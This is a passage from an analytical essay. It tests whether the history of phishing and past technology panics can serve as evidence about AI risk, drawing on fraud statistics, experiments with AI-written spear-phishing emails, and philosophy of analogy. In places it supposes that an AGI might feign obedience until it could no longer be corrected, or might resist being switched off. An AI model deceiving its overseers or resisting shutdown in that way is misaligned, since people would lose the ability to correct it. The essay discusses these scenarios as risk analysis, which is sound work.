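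Good defences also spread slowly. In 1967, Petersen and Turn recommended passwords that work only once. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, found that in late 2025 only 47% of businesses used two-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password. Failure to foresee the danger does not explain most of this delay.

As passwords became harder to exploit, fraudsters increasingly persuaded people to make payments themselves. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* shows that British losses to impersonation scams and to fake instructions from company bosses fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. Comparable figures go back only to 2020, but the shift fits Ekblom's account of offenders who adapt when defenders block one method.

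### What online fraud costs now

The longest official series comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from the public. People reported losses of $17.8 million in 2001 and $20.9 billion in 2025, the latter up 26% from the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Some of this growth reflects inflation, the spread of the internet and a greater readiness to report, but it would still be hard to call the problem solved.

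Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, but the reported losses rose from $19 million to $216 million. Even the higher sum understates the losses from phishing, because the FBI gives each complaint only one crime type. If a criminal steals a password by phishing and then uses the email account to redirect a company's payment, the FBI may record the loss as "business email compromise", which cost $3 billion in 2025 and nearly as much in 2023.

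Most attacks do little damage. DSIT found that 38% of British businesses had experienced phishing in the past year, down from 42% two years earlier. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack of any kind at £0, and one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) estimates that fraud affects about one payment in 10,000. A defender of the argument from coping could fairly say that few people would give up electronic payments to avoid a risk of that size.

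British banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's authorisation in 2025, according to UK Finance, their trade body. Criminals still stole £1.28 billion in all, 4% more than in 2024. Since late 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending money, and in the first year victims got back 88% of the losses that the rules covered. Reimbursement makes fraud much easier for victims to bear, but UK Finance points out that the criminals still keep the money.

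Refunds can't undo all the harm. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment scams and referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention.

### AI in fraud and hacking

Matthew Caldwell and colleagues at University College London tried to anticipate crimes like these before chatbots were in wide use. For *AI-enabled future crime* (2020), they searched research papers, news reports and fiction for ways criminals might use or attack AI, and grouped them into 20 types. They then asked 31 people from universities, companies and public bodies to look 15 years ahead and judge each type by its harm, its profit to criminals, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop.

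The participants were most concerned about six:

- imitating people in audio or video;
- using driverless vehicles as weapons;
- phishing messages tailored to each victim;
- disrupting systems that AI controls;
- large-scale blackmail;
- fake news written by AI.

They put cyber-attacks that use machine learning in the middle group, along with "snake oil", the sale of bogus services as AI. They put small robots that burgle houses near the bottom.

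Five years later, the FBI counted complaints that mention AI for the first time. It received 22,364 in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Criminals used AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and to fake endorsements by celebrities and executives, so the participants were right to worry about imitation and tailoring. The count also includes blackmail, with 1,764 extortion complaints that mention AI, though those losses came to only $3 million. We can't use the count to test the fear about driverless vehicles, because people would not report such an attack to a centre for internet crime.

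The FBI's count is also rough. It includes any complaint that refers to AI, so it probably includes some about fraudsters who merely advertised an "AI" trading system, which would be snake oil in the UCL sense. It also misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine, and the FBI thinks there are many of them.

Experiments give a better idea of what AI adds to phishing. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent emails to 112 students. Between 30% and 44% clicked on a link in messages written by GPT-4, against 69% to 79% for messages that people wrote by following expert rules. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and another team tested an AI system that looked up each target online, wrote a personal email and sent it. They divided 101 volunteers into four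 groups. The share who clicked on a link was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for the AI system working alone, 54% for human experts and 56% for AI with some human help.

The groups in the 2024 experiment were small, and the experiment measured clicks rather than money lost. The click rate was also lower when Heiding worked with Reuters in 2025 to send emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The 2024 experiment is strong evidence that AI could match a skilled human at this task, but we can't infer much from it about how many people would fall for the emails in ordinary life.

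AI has also become better at breaking into computers, which the UCL participants had ranked below fake news. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most capable models could take over simulated company networks that earlier models had failed to take over. A simulation can't show how often such attacks would succeed against real companies.

### Why phishing stayed bearable

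The history of phishing and car theft suggests six conditions that made coping possible:

- **The harm was limited.** A fraud could ruin a family or cost a company millions, but everyone else could carry on.
- **It was visible.** Victims usually noticed the missing money or the missing car.
- **It was repeated.** Criminals used the same trick many times, so defenders could study it.
- **It was recoverable.** Banks could refund money, and users could change their passwords.
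- **The attackers were human.** They needed time and pay, and many were afraid of prison.
- **Defenders had years.** They could afford to be slow, and they were.

Most AI-assisted crime still causes limited, repeated and partly recoverable harm. A cloned voice that asks for money costs the victim about as much as a human impostor would, and a bank can try to stop the payment in the same way. The exceptions are crimes that could harm very many people at once. Ekblom warned that if one offender learns to defeat a standard car lock, all of them soon will, much as blight spreads through a field planted with a single crop. An AI system that found a flaw in widely used software could exploit it in thousands of places before anyone repaired it. A criminal who used AI to help make a pathogen could cause irreversible harm.

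The harm is becoming less visible. In 2025, 78% of the victims the FBI contacted about cryptocurrency scams did not know they were being scammed. These scams can run for months, and AI makes it cheaper to keep up the conversation with victims.

The biggest change with AI is that attackers need less human labour, though people still direct the crimes and the police can still arrest them. Nicholas Carlini (2025), in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, points out that a convincing personal attack used to take hours or days of research, so it was worthwhile only against valuable targets. Most people also have scruples about taking an old person's savings. In his view, AI removes both limits. The scam centres of Southeast Asia, which the FBI says use trafficking victims as forced labour, show how labour-intensive fraud has been until now.

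Defenders have less time, but they also have AI. Software companies can repair a flaw within days once they know about it, and the value of the fraud that British banks prevented rose by 11% in 2025, faster than the amount criminals stole. Laws take longer to fix. Schneier cites a 2017 American tax law that accidentally charged bereaved military families thousands of dollars. Everyone agreed it was a mistake, but Congress did not correct it until December 2019. On this evidence, societies will probably cope with most AI-assisted fraud as they coped with phishing, by paying for it, though the cost may be much higher.

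### Would the same conditions hold for an AGI?

Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a misaligned AI system. By Wall's test, this is very different from phishing, because tailored phishing would still be phishing without AI, while loss of control over an AGI would not exist.

Harm from an AGI might not be limited, since the AGI could act in many places at once. The harm might also be hidden. Owners notice when a car is stolen, even if the thief hides from the police, but a capable AGI that expected people to correct it would have a reason to appear obedient until they no longer could. If it succeeded, the harm would happen only once and people could not recover from it, because they would have lost the means to try again.

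Some defences that work against human attackers may not work against an AGI. Ekblom distinguishes deterrence, which relies on an offender's fear of the consequences, from measures that make the crime physically harder. Prison would not deter an AI system, and nobody knows whether any other threat would. Barriers could still work, because a system without access to a bank's computers can't empty its accounts, whatever the system's goals, unless it finds a way in or persuades somebody to let it in. Security keys are a better model here than warnings or prosecutions, because they protect people without relying on their judgement or on the thief's fear of arrest.

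Societies' record of coping with fraud and theft gives little reason to expect that people would recover from losing control of AI, but it doesn't make losing control likely.

A defender of the argument from coping can reply that loss of control would not come all at once. If AI improves gradually, as Hanson expects, weaker systems will misbehave first, and their failures will be small, visible and repeated enough to learn from. This is a good reply, and it makes the speed of progress one of the most important disagreements in the debate, but it requires people to act on the early failures. With phishing, the losses were obvious and the remedies were known, yet after thirty years fewer than half of British businesses had added a second login step beyond the password.

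## When is a comparison with the past evidence about the future?

Philosophers of science have developed fairly simple checks for whether a comparison with a past case, such as phishing, is evidence about a new one. The checks rarely settle an argument, but they show which claim somebody needs to defend.

### Similarities, differences and unknowns

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that living creatures inhabit the other planets, since they go round the sun and turn on an axis like the Earth, and several have moons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses his argument to illustrate the usual form of reasoning by analogy. The source (here, the Earth) and the target (the other planets) share some known features, the source has a further feature, and so the target may have it too.

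The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Borrowing some terms from John Maynard Keynes, she called the features they share the positive analogy and their known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is what we know about the source but have not yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. If the Earth is the source and Mars the target, having a moon belongs to the positive analogy and Mars's colder climate to the negative. Life, which Reid wanted to infer, belongs to the neutral analogy.

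Many similarities are irrelevant to an analogy, so counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", applied to lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared logic gives us no reason to infer that lines of the same length do.

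A similarity between two cases can weaken an argument from one to the other. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica but a worse candidate for life, because cold is an obstacle. Similarly, an AGI connected to millions of computers would be more like email than an AGI on one isolated machine would be, but those connections would make its failures harder to contain.

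Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the inferred one. She also rejected any analogy whose target was known to lack an essential feature of the source. Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, thinks these rules are on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He guessed that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, as they attracted electricity indoors. The guess was worth testing even though he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction.

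Bartha's own account requires a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, such as a cause or a strong statistical pattern. It also requires reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, with no known difference that would break it. People who use an analogy should therefore state the connection before they list similarities, because only similarities that play a part in it are relevant.

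Another philosopher, John Norton, doubts that any general test will work, because each good analogy depends on particular facts. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that the moon had mountains. He was right because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha replies that Norton's approach is little help when people don't know whether the two cases share such a fact, which is the usual situation with AGI. In practice, though, both would ask what would have to be true for the comparison to work, and then look for evidence of it.

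### Testing the phishing comparison

The table applies these checks to phishing both as a reason for worry (the argument from unforeseen harms) and as a reason for reassurance (the argument from coping).

| | Worried version | Reassuring version |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Almost nobody foresaw phishing when computers were new | Societies lived with phishing once it appeared |
| What people infer | AGI will bring harms that nobody has imagined | Societies will live with the harms of AGI |
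| Shared features | The technology has many uses, and some depend on later inventions and customers | Some people will abuse the technology, and others will want to stop them |
| Known differences | Researchers can study precursor systems, and people described loss of control long ago | Phishing software follows a criminal's plan, while an AGI could make plans of its own |
| Unknowns | Whether the surprises will be minor or disastrous | Whether early failures will be small, visible and repairable |
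| Causal link claimed | People can't foresee a harm in detail until they know who will use a technology and how | Losses were limited, visible, repeated and recoverable, so defenders could learn from them |
| Conclusion that survives | AGI will probably cause some harm in a form that nobody has described | Societies will probably cope with AI-assisted crimes that resemble phishing |

The worried version passes fairly well because its causal link concerns the limits of human foresight, which will probably be much the same for AGI. But it does not cover loss of control, the danger people discuss most, which early observers did raise. *Mocking AI Panic* quotes a radio talk in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told a Canadian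 parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that Turing and his colleague I.J. Good were already thinking about how to control such a system. Anyone who fears loss of control therefore needs a better precedent than phishing, a harm that early observers missed.

Whether the reassuring comparison holds depends on who or what causes the harm. Schneier writes that people could use AI systems to hack, or the systems could become hackers themselves, finding and exploiting weaknesses in social, economic and political systems. Phishing is a fair precedent for people who use AI to hack, but a much weaker one for an AGI that pursues its own aims.

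Nobody has seen an AGI hide its faults, so we don't know whether one would or whether people could recover. This uncertainty is not enough to refute the comparison, but the history of phishing gives the reassuring argument no support where it most needs it. Hanson's view that AI will improve gradually could supply that support, but the argument would then rest mainly on his evidence about the pace of innovation.

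The result depends partly on who fills in the table. A different author might leave out precursor systems or add the speed of AI progress. But a disagreement about one row is much clearer than one about whether AGI is "like" phishing.

### Four uses of a historical case

People use historical cases for at least four purposes, and a case that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

A single real case can show that something is possible, as long as nothing known about the new case rules it out. Phishing shows that a useful technology can bring a crime that almost nobody expected, and the colonisation of Australia shows that a stronger society can dispossess a weaker one. Charles Darwin used the breeding of domestic animals similarly. He wrote in 1860 that it made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", but he thought this was reason enough to see how many facts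 the idea could explain.

To estimate how often something happens, researchers have to collect cases without regard to how they turned out, then count how many had the outcome and how many did not. A list of disasters cannot provide this estimate by itself, and neither can a list of technologies that people survived, which suffers from survivorship bias.

A past case can also suggest how something might come about. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and tests on animals and later on people showed that he was right. Such a suggestion can also be wrong. Some nineteenth-century physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and for years searched the light that atoms give off for the regular patterns of musical notes, until quantum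 theory explained that light in an entirely different way.

A mechanism suggested by history still has to be tested in the case we want to predict. For example, the history of AOL suggests that a fast-growing company will put off protecting its customers while growth is worth more than the losses. Anyone can check whether AI companies are doing this now, and the findings will be evidence about AI regardless of what happened at AOL.

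Finally, a case can make an idea vivid. It doesn't have to be evidence to do this, but it shouldn't leave listeners believing more than the speaker has argued for. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the metaphors and analogies people use for AI can strongly affect policy.

The easiest mistake is to treat something as likely because a past case shows it is possible. One plane crash proves that planes can crash, but the crash rate depends on whether there were ten flights or ten million. People who are worried about AI make this mistake when they describe one conquest or one surprise and conclude that AI will probably turn out the same way. People who are reassuring about AI make it when they rely on the history of cars, which shows that societies can make a dangerous technology tolerable through regulation, but not how often they succeed.

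The word "plausible" makes the mistake harder to notice. Bartha points out that it can mean either that an idea deserves investigation or that it is probable to some degree. A listener may agree that a claim about AI deserves investigation and later remember having accepted it as probable.

### When a case leaves the odds unchanged

Even a true and striking case may be no evidence for a claim. To find out, ask how likely the case would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. The comparison goes into a standard formula, the odds form of Bayes' rule:

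New odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that societies would cope with AGI, which is odds of 4 to 1. She then learns that societies coped with phishing. She thinks they had a 90% chance of doing so whether or not they would cope with AGI, because phishing never threatened anyone's ability to respond. The evidence therefore multiplies her odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.9, which is 1, so they stay at 4 to 1.

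Her friend starts from the same odds but thinks that success against phishing partly reflects the quality of governments and companies, which would also have to deal with AGI. He puts the chance that societies would cope with phishing at 90% if they will also cope with AGI, and at 60% if they will not. This success therefore multiplies his odds by 1.5, raising them to 6 to 1, or about 86%.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. The two friends accept the same history but differ over whether some common cause connects success against phishing with success against AGI, which is much the same connection that Bartha asks for. Adding more cases won't help if each is equally likely either way, because each one only multiplies the odds by 1.

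The same test applies when someone cites phishing as a reason to worry about AI. People in 1940 would have failed to foresee phishing whether AGI eventually turned out to be disastrous or merely inconvenient. Their failure is evidence that forecasters miss things, but it barely changes the odds of a disaster.

### Which past cases should count?

To get a base rate, a forecaster must choose a reference class, and different classes can give very different answers. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) gives the example of a rodeo that 1,000 people attend but only 10 pay to enter. The chance that Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout at the rodeo, did not pay is 99% if the class is everyone there, 10% if it is the ten former scouts, nine of whom paid, and 33% if it is the three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there, so nobody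 has data on the class that fits him best.

We can work out from the numbers that Alfred paid. If he had not, the nine scouts and two Canadians who paid would be eleven different people, but only ten people paid. Knowing how the groups overlap settles the question, which choosing between the groups could not do, but forecasters seldom have this kind of information.

Insurers often face a trade-off when choosing which class of people to compare a customer with. An insurer who requires everyone in the class to be exactly like the customer will have no one in it. Relaxing the requirement allows many possible classes, each with its own death rate.

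Some reference classes are better than others. Roth and Tolbert recount how a white woman at a Washington club ordered the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and she seems to have judged him by his race. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. Uniforms were a much better guide than race because the club issued them to the people who did that job. Similarly, a reference class for AGI should depend on features that help produce the outcome, such as whether people could correct early failures, rather than on the much less informative label "technology".

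Roth and Tolbert show that statistics can greatly reduce the reference class problem when there are many predictions. If two models disagree about a large number of hospital patients, the hospital can use those patients' outcomes to show that at least one model was wrong. This doesn't work for a single event, such as the arrival of AGI. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions. He thought he could dissolve part of it by treating all probabilities as conditional, but conceded that the practical part remains.

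A forecaster can at least report the answers from several classes and explain why one seems more relevant. It is less honest to present one answer as "the outside view", as if history had only one. The term originally meant forecasting from a reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people now use it for very different methods, including:

- extending a trend into the future;
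- combining the results of several methods;
- deferring to experts or to a crowd;
- adjusting an estimate to allow for a suspected bias;
- doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction.

Kokotajlo's impression was that only about a fifth of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. He thought people were wrongly crediting the other methods with the research that supports reference classes. Someone who says that "on the outside view" an AI catastrophe is unlikely may have counted cases, or may just find the idea strange. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. He considered an analogy to be like a reference class with lower standards, since the cases can be few and the similarities loose. By that standard, a comparison between future AI and phishing alone is only an analogy.

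He also rejects the idea that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI arrive. He thinks the lack of precedent is a reason to rely on it less, because the method would work far better if there were many past arrivals to examine.

A reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes to abandon those. Another reader found a real difference behind the term, since the outside methods mostly look for patterns and the inside methods mostly for mechanisms. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask what people mean by the term. Kokotajlo called this very sensible but still preferred his own advice. The milder advice would probably prevent most of the confusion.

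### Should people stop using analogies for AI?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that people should rely on analogies much less. He lists ten comparisons people have made with AI, including nuclear weapons, an engineered virus and a superior alien species. His main complaint is that they give the impression of a detailed and credible model of AI when there may be none behind them.

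Barnett also argues that people pick the comparisons that suit them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but attack you as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it is a better guide to what is likely than the dog.

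One could defend comparing AI systems to chimpanzees by pointing out that people have domesticated very few species. One could also defend comparing them to dogs, because breeders selected dogs for good behaviour, much as developers use training to select for it in AI systems. Both arguments are reasonable, so the choice of animal depends on what one already believes about training.

Barnett makes a deeper objection to the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but most people don't make that their overriding aim, so some researchers infer that AI systems could also end up with aims their training did not intend. Barnett asks why they don't compare AI with a person learning over a lifetime instead. He cites the researcher Quintin Pope, who argues that modern behaviour is not an example of a trained system failing in a new environment, because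 each person learns afresh in the environment they grow up in. In Bartha's terms, Pope denies that the connection holds even in the source, human evolution.

Barnett still allows analogies that explain or illustrate an idea. He also accepts historical cases as evidence if someone searches for all the relevant ones, including those that count against the claim. Otherwise, he wants people to argue directly about how AI systems work.

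David Manheim replied that the systems in question don't exist yet, so nobody can simply describe how they work. Barnett pictured AI systems that companies shape to fill human roles and that improve gradually, and he called this a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim objected that Barnett had not explained the reasoning behind it, and called it "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". When an analogy is explicit, everybody can at least see what the argument is. Manheim's objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks that avoiding analogies is enough to make an argument rigorous. It does less to show that analogies are good evidence, and Barnett had said that he did not mean his picture as an argument.

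Chris Leong defended analogies because most people need something concrete to hold on to. He suggested pairing each analogy with a plausible rival and explaining which is closer to AI and why. He thought Cotra's conversation had partly done this, since it also covered the view that AI is a tool like Google Maps. Barnett answered that few thoughtful optimists would choose that comparison. Leong's suggestion therefore works only if an opponent would defend the rival analogy. Someone who uses phishing to argue that the surprises of AGI will be bearable could pair it with McKee's pandemic analogy, and would then have to explain why AGI is more like phishing than a pandemic.

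Analogies can also help people quickly find where they disagree. Someone who prefers to compare AI to a golden retriever probably thinks that training changes an AI system's aims deeply, while someone who prefers the chimpanzee thinks the change may be shallow. They can then set the analogies aside and examine how deeply training changes existing AI systems.

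## Do past false alarms show that fears about AI are exaggerated?

People have often panicked about technologies that turned out to be fairly harmless, so public alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. But past false alarms don't show that AI is safe. The best-known ones come from lists of fears that now look silly, and researchers who examined 88 alleged false alarms about health and the environment accepted that label for only four.

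### A long history of panics

On 6 June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay comparing fear of AI to a "moral panic". He wanted people to stop "freaking out", as Guzman reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (2023). Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes its main historical claim, that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off such a panic. Andreessen accepted that a panic may start from a legitimate concern but thought it then inflates the concern into hysteria.

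About two weeks later Yann LeCun, then at Meta, used a similar argument in a public debate in Toronto, where he opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat (Munk Debates, *Munk Dialogue on AI*, 2023). He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, that the Catholic Church feared printing would cost it control of dogma, and that people once believed train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. When Yoshua Bengio, speaking for the motion, called AI unprecedented because it could design improved copies of itself, LeCun answered that people had said the same of computers fifty years earlier.

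In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how the American paediatrician Mary Preston studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People had similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century, and later about comic books, television, video games and social media.

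In Orben's account, each panic goes through four stages. People begin to worry about a new technology, often because they connect it with a social change that already troubles them. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no general theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they can give useful advice, the public turns its attention to a newer technology and the cycle starts again.

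This account strengthens the argument from false alarms more than a list of embarrassing quotations could. If people panic about safe and dangerous technologies alike, their panic about AI is only weak evidence that AI is dangerous.

Someone who feared AI only because everyone else did should go back to what they would have thought otherwise, which may or may not be reassuring. But the argument does not weaken reasons for worry that don't depend on the public mood, such as the claim that a capable system would resist being switched off.

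Orben complains that research is repetitive and too slow to guide policy. She does not conclude that new technologies are harmless. She also observes that the earlier panics ended because people moved on to the next technology, not because of evidence. A fear can therefore fade without anyone having refuted it. The panics she describes were mostly about children's health and behaviour, so they are a better precedent for worries about children and chatbots than for worries about human extinction.

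### Who chose the examples?

Critics replied that Andreessen and LeCun's examples suffer from survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that passed some selection. Writing, printing and trains are on the list because the fears about them now look foolish. People who warned that airships were too dangerous for mass transport were right, so nobody cites airships. The list can show only that people overestimated the dangers of technologies that proved safe, which applies to AI only if we already know that AI is safe.

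The fear about breathing on trains was wrong, but some of LeCun's other examples are not clear false alarms. The Church did lose much of its control over doctrine after printing spread, and people who can write things down probably do memorise less. The warnings about both were fairly accurate, though most people now welcome the changes.

A good reply to the charge of survivorship bias is that people made trains and engines safe by correcting their faults. There are many more dangerous ways to build an engine than safe ones, and engines caught fire many times before engineers found designs that rarely do. They also added firewalls and fire suppression for the fires that still occurred. On this view, the technologies on the list are alike in a relevant way because people could correct them, and people can correct AI in the same way. LeCun's comparison with jet engines relies on the same idea.

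The reply is plausible, but it is inconsistent with the original argument that the fears were exaggerated. If engines became safe because engineers corrected them, then the danger was real, and the people who warned about fires were not exaggerating. The remaining argument is that people learn to cope with such dangers, and it still depends on all of its conditions. People sometimes give up on a technology, as they did with airships, because they can't make it safe enough or can't do so at a reasonable price.

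### What a fair sample would need

To find out how far to trust warnings, a researcher would have to decide in advance what counts as a warning and as serious harm, then sort a fair sample of technologies into four groups. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Seriously harmful | Not seriously harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People warned about it | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Nobody warned about it | 5 | 95 | 100 |

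In this imaginary history, 80% of warnings were false alarms, so Andreessen would be right that people usually overestimate the danger. But the technologies that prompted warnings were four times as likely to be harmful as the others (20% versus 5%), so the warnings would still help people choose which technologies to examine first.

Now suppose that 20 of the technologies without warnings had also proved harmful. Warnings would then be useless as a guide, although the share of false alarms would still be 80%. Someone who counted only false alarms couldn't tell these two histories apart, because they differ in how many of the technologies without warnings proved harmful.

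People on both sides of the AI debate collect examples of either silly old fears, which come only from the 80 cases in the table, or tragically ignored warnings, which come only from the 20. A real table would also need to record how bad each harm was, since one catastrophe could outweigh many false alarms.

### The 88 alleged false alarms

The nearest thing to a real sample comes from research on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should sometimes act against a danger before it is proven. Critics say the principle leads to needless regulation. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* was published in 2001. Its editors had invited industry representatives to send examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. All the volume's case studies were therefore of warnings that governments had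 failed to act on, which makes it as selective as LeCun's list.

To fill this gap, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner looked for false alarms for their 2007 paper, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a few books and articles by critics of regulation. Hansen and Tickner later retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's second volume.

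They accepted a case only if the authorities had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. They looked first for reviews by international scientific panels, then for reviews by national agencies, and used individual studies only if they found neither. The counts below come from their full list of cases.

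| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Governments took no regulatory action | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
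| The alarm was false and led to regulation | 4 | Saccharin |

The four false alarms concerned saccharin (an artificial sweetener), swine flu in the United States in 1976, harm to consumers from irradiated food, and the expected return of a maize disease in 1971. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored.

The study weakens Andreessen's argument less than the figure of four out of 88 suggests, because the researchers set out to count unnecessary regulations and he is talking about unnecessary fear. The scare about vaccines and autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it put many British parents off vaccinating their children, but the researchers did not count it because governments went on recommending the vaccine. A real risk can also be exaggerated. The researchers classed acid rain as real because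 it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially spruce and fir at high altitude, although an American government assessment in 1996 had found no known harm to most forests.

The main published criticism concerns the 28 real risks. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of the study but argued that its criteria could label a risk real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He wrote that the researchers sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently but stand by the overall result.

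Even a reader who accepts nearly all of these objections would find about as many real risks as false alarms in the study, whose list was compiled from the writings of people who thought every item was a false alarm. Leaving aside the unsettled and mixed cases, there are 28 real risks and 4 false alarms. If all 11 of the alarms that governments did not act on were also false, the count would be 28 to 15. If half of the real risks were also unproven, it would be 14 to 15.

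None of these figures is a base rate for warnings in general, because the researchers began with disputed alarms. That excluded the warnings that everyone now accepts and the harmful products that nobody warned about. Most of the cases also concern chemicals, food and medicine, which are not much like AI.

### One warning that was right and one that was wrong

In the early 1920s engineers at General Motors found that adding a lead compound to petrol made engines run more smoothly. Five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant in 1924. The next year Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust fumes would poison the public so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales, but a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed in 1926. The United States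 began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Leaded petrol is part of the same history of technology as trains and radio, but lists of foolish fears leave it out. It also shows that a warning can't be reliably labelled a "false alarm" before the evidence is in, because for about fifty years the industry could point out that the predicted disaster had not come. Even now, people classify the same case in opposite ways. The Nature Institute names mercury in fish and the insecticide DDT among the ignored warnings in the European report, but both were also among the 88 alleged false alarms.

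Someone could object that the comparison flatters today's worriers, because Henderson was an expert and most people who panic are not. Some people who worry about AI are experts too. Unlike Socrates, who had no part in inventing writing, Bengio helped to invent the methods behind modern AI, although experts can also raise false alarms.

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one died after joining a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had other reasons for concern, including a theory that major epidemics came every eleven years and that the next was due in 1977. President Gerald Ford consulted the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. One member of an advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine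 and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

The epidemic never came. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December, because more of them than expected were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal. Vaccination, lawsuits and compensation together cost roughly $225 million.

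Hansen and Tickner count this as a false alarm, but they doubt that the decision was wrong given what scientists knew. Their figures support this doubt. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. Even without counting the deaths, spending $225 million to prevent a repeat would have been worthwhile if the chance of one was about 6% or more. The vaccine would not have prevented every case and caused some deaths itself, so the true threshold was higher, but it could still have been far below 50%.

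It can therefore make sense to act on a type of warning that usually proves false. Whether that holds for AI depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how burdensome the precautions would be. The number of past false alarms is at most a rough guide to how likely the harm is.

### Has survival taught us anything?

A stronger-sounding version of the argument is that no technology has ever destroyed humanity. This is true, and it is harder to dismiss as cherry-picking because it covers every technology. But estimating risk from it requires deciding what to count.

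The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating a chance from a record of past trials. If an event has happened s times in n trials, his rule of succession puts its chance in the next trial at:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

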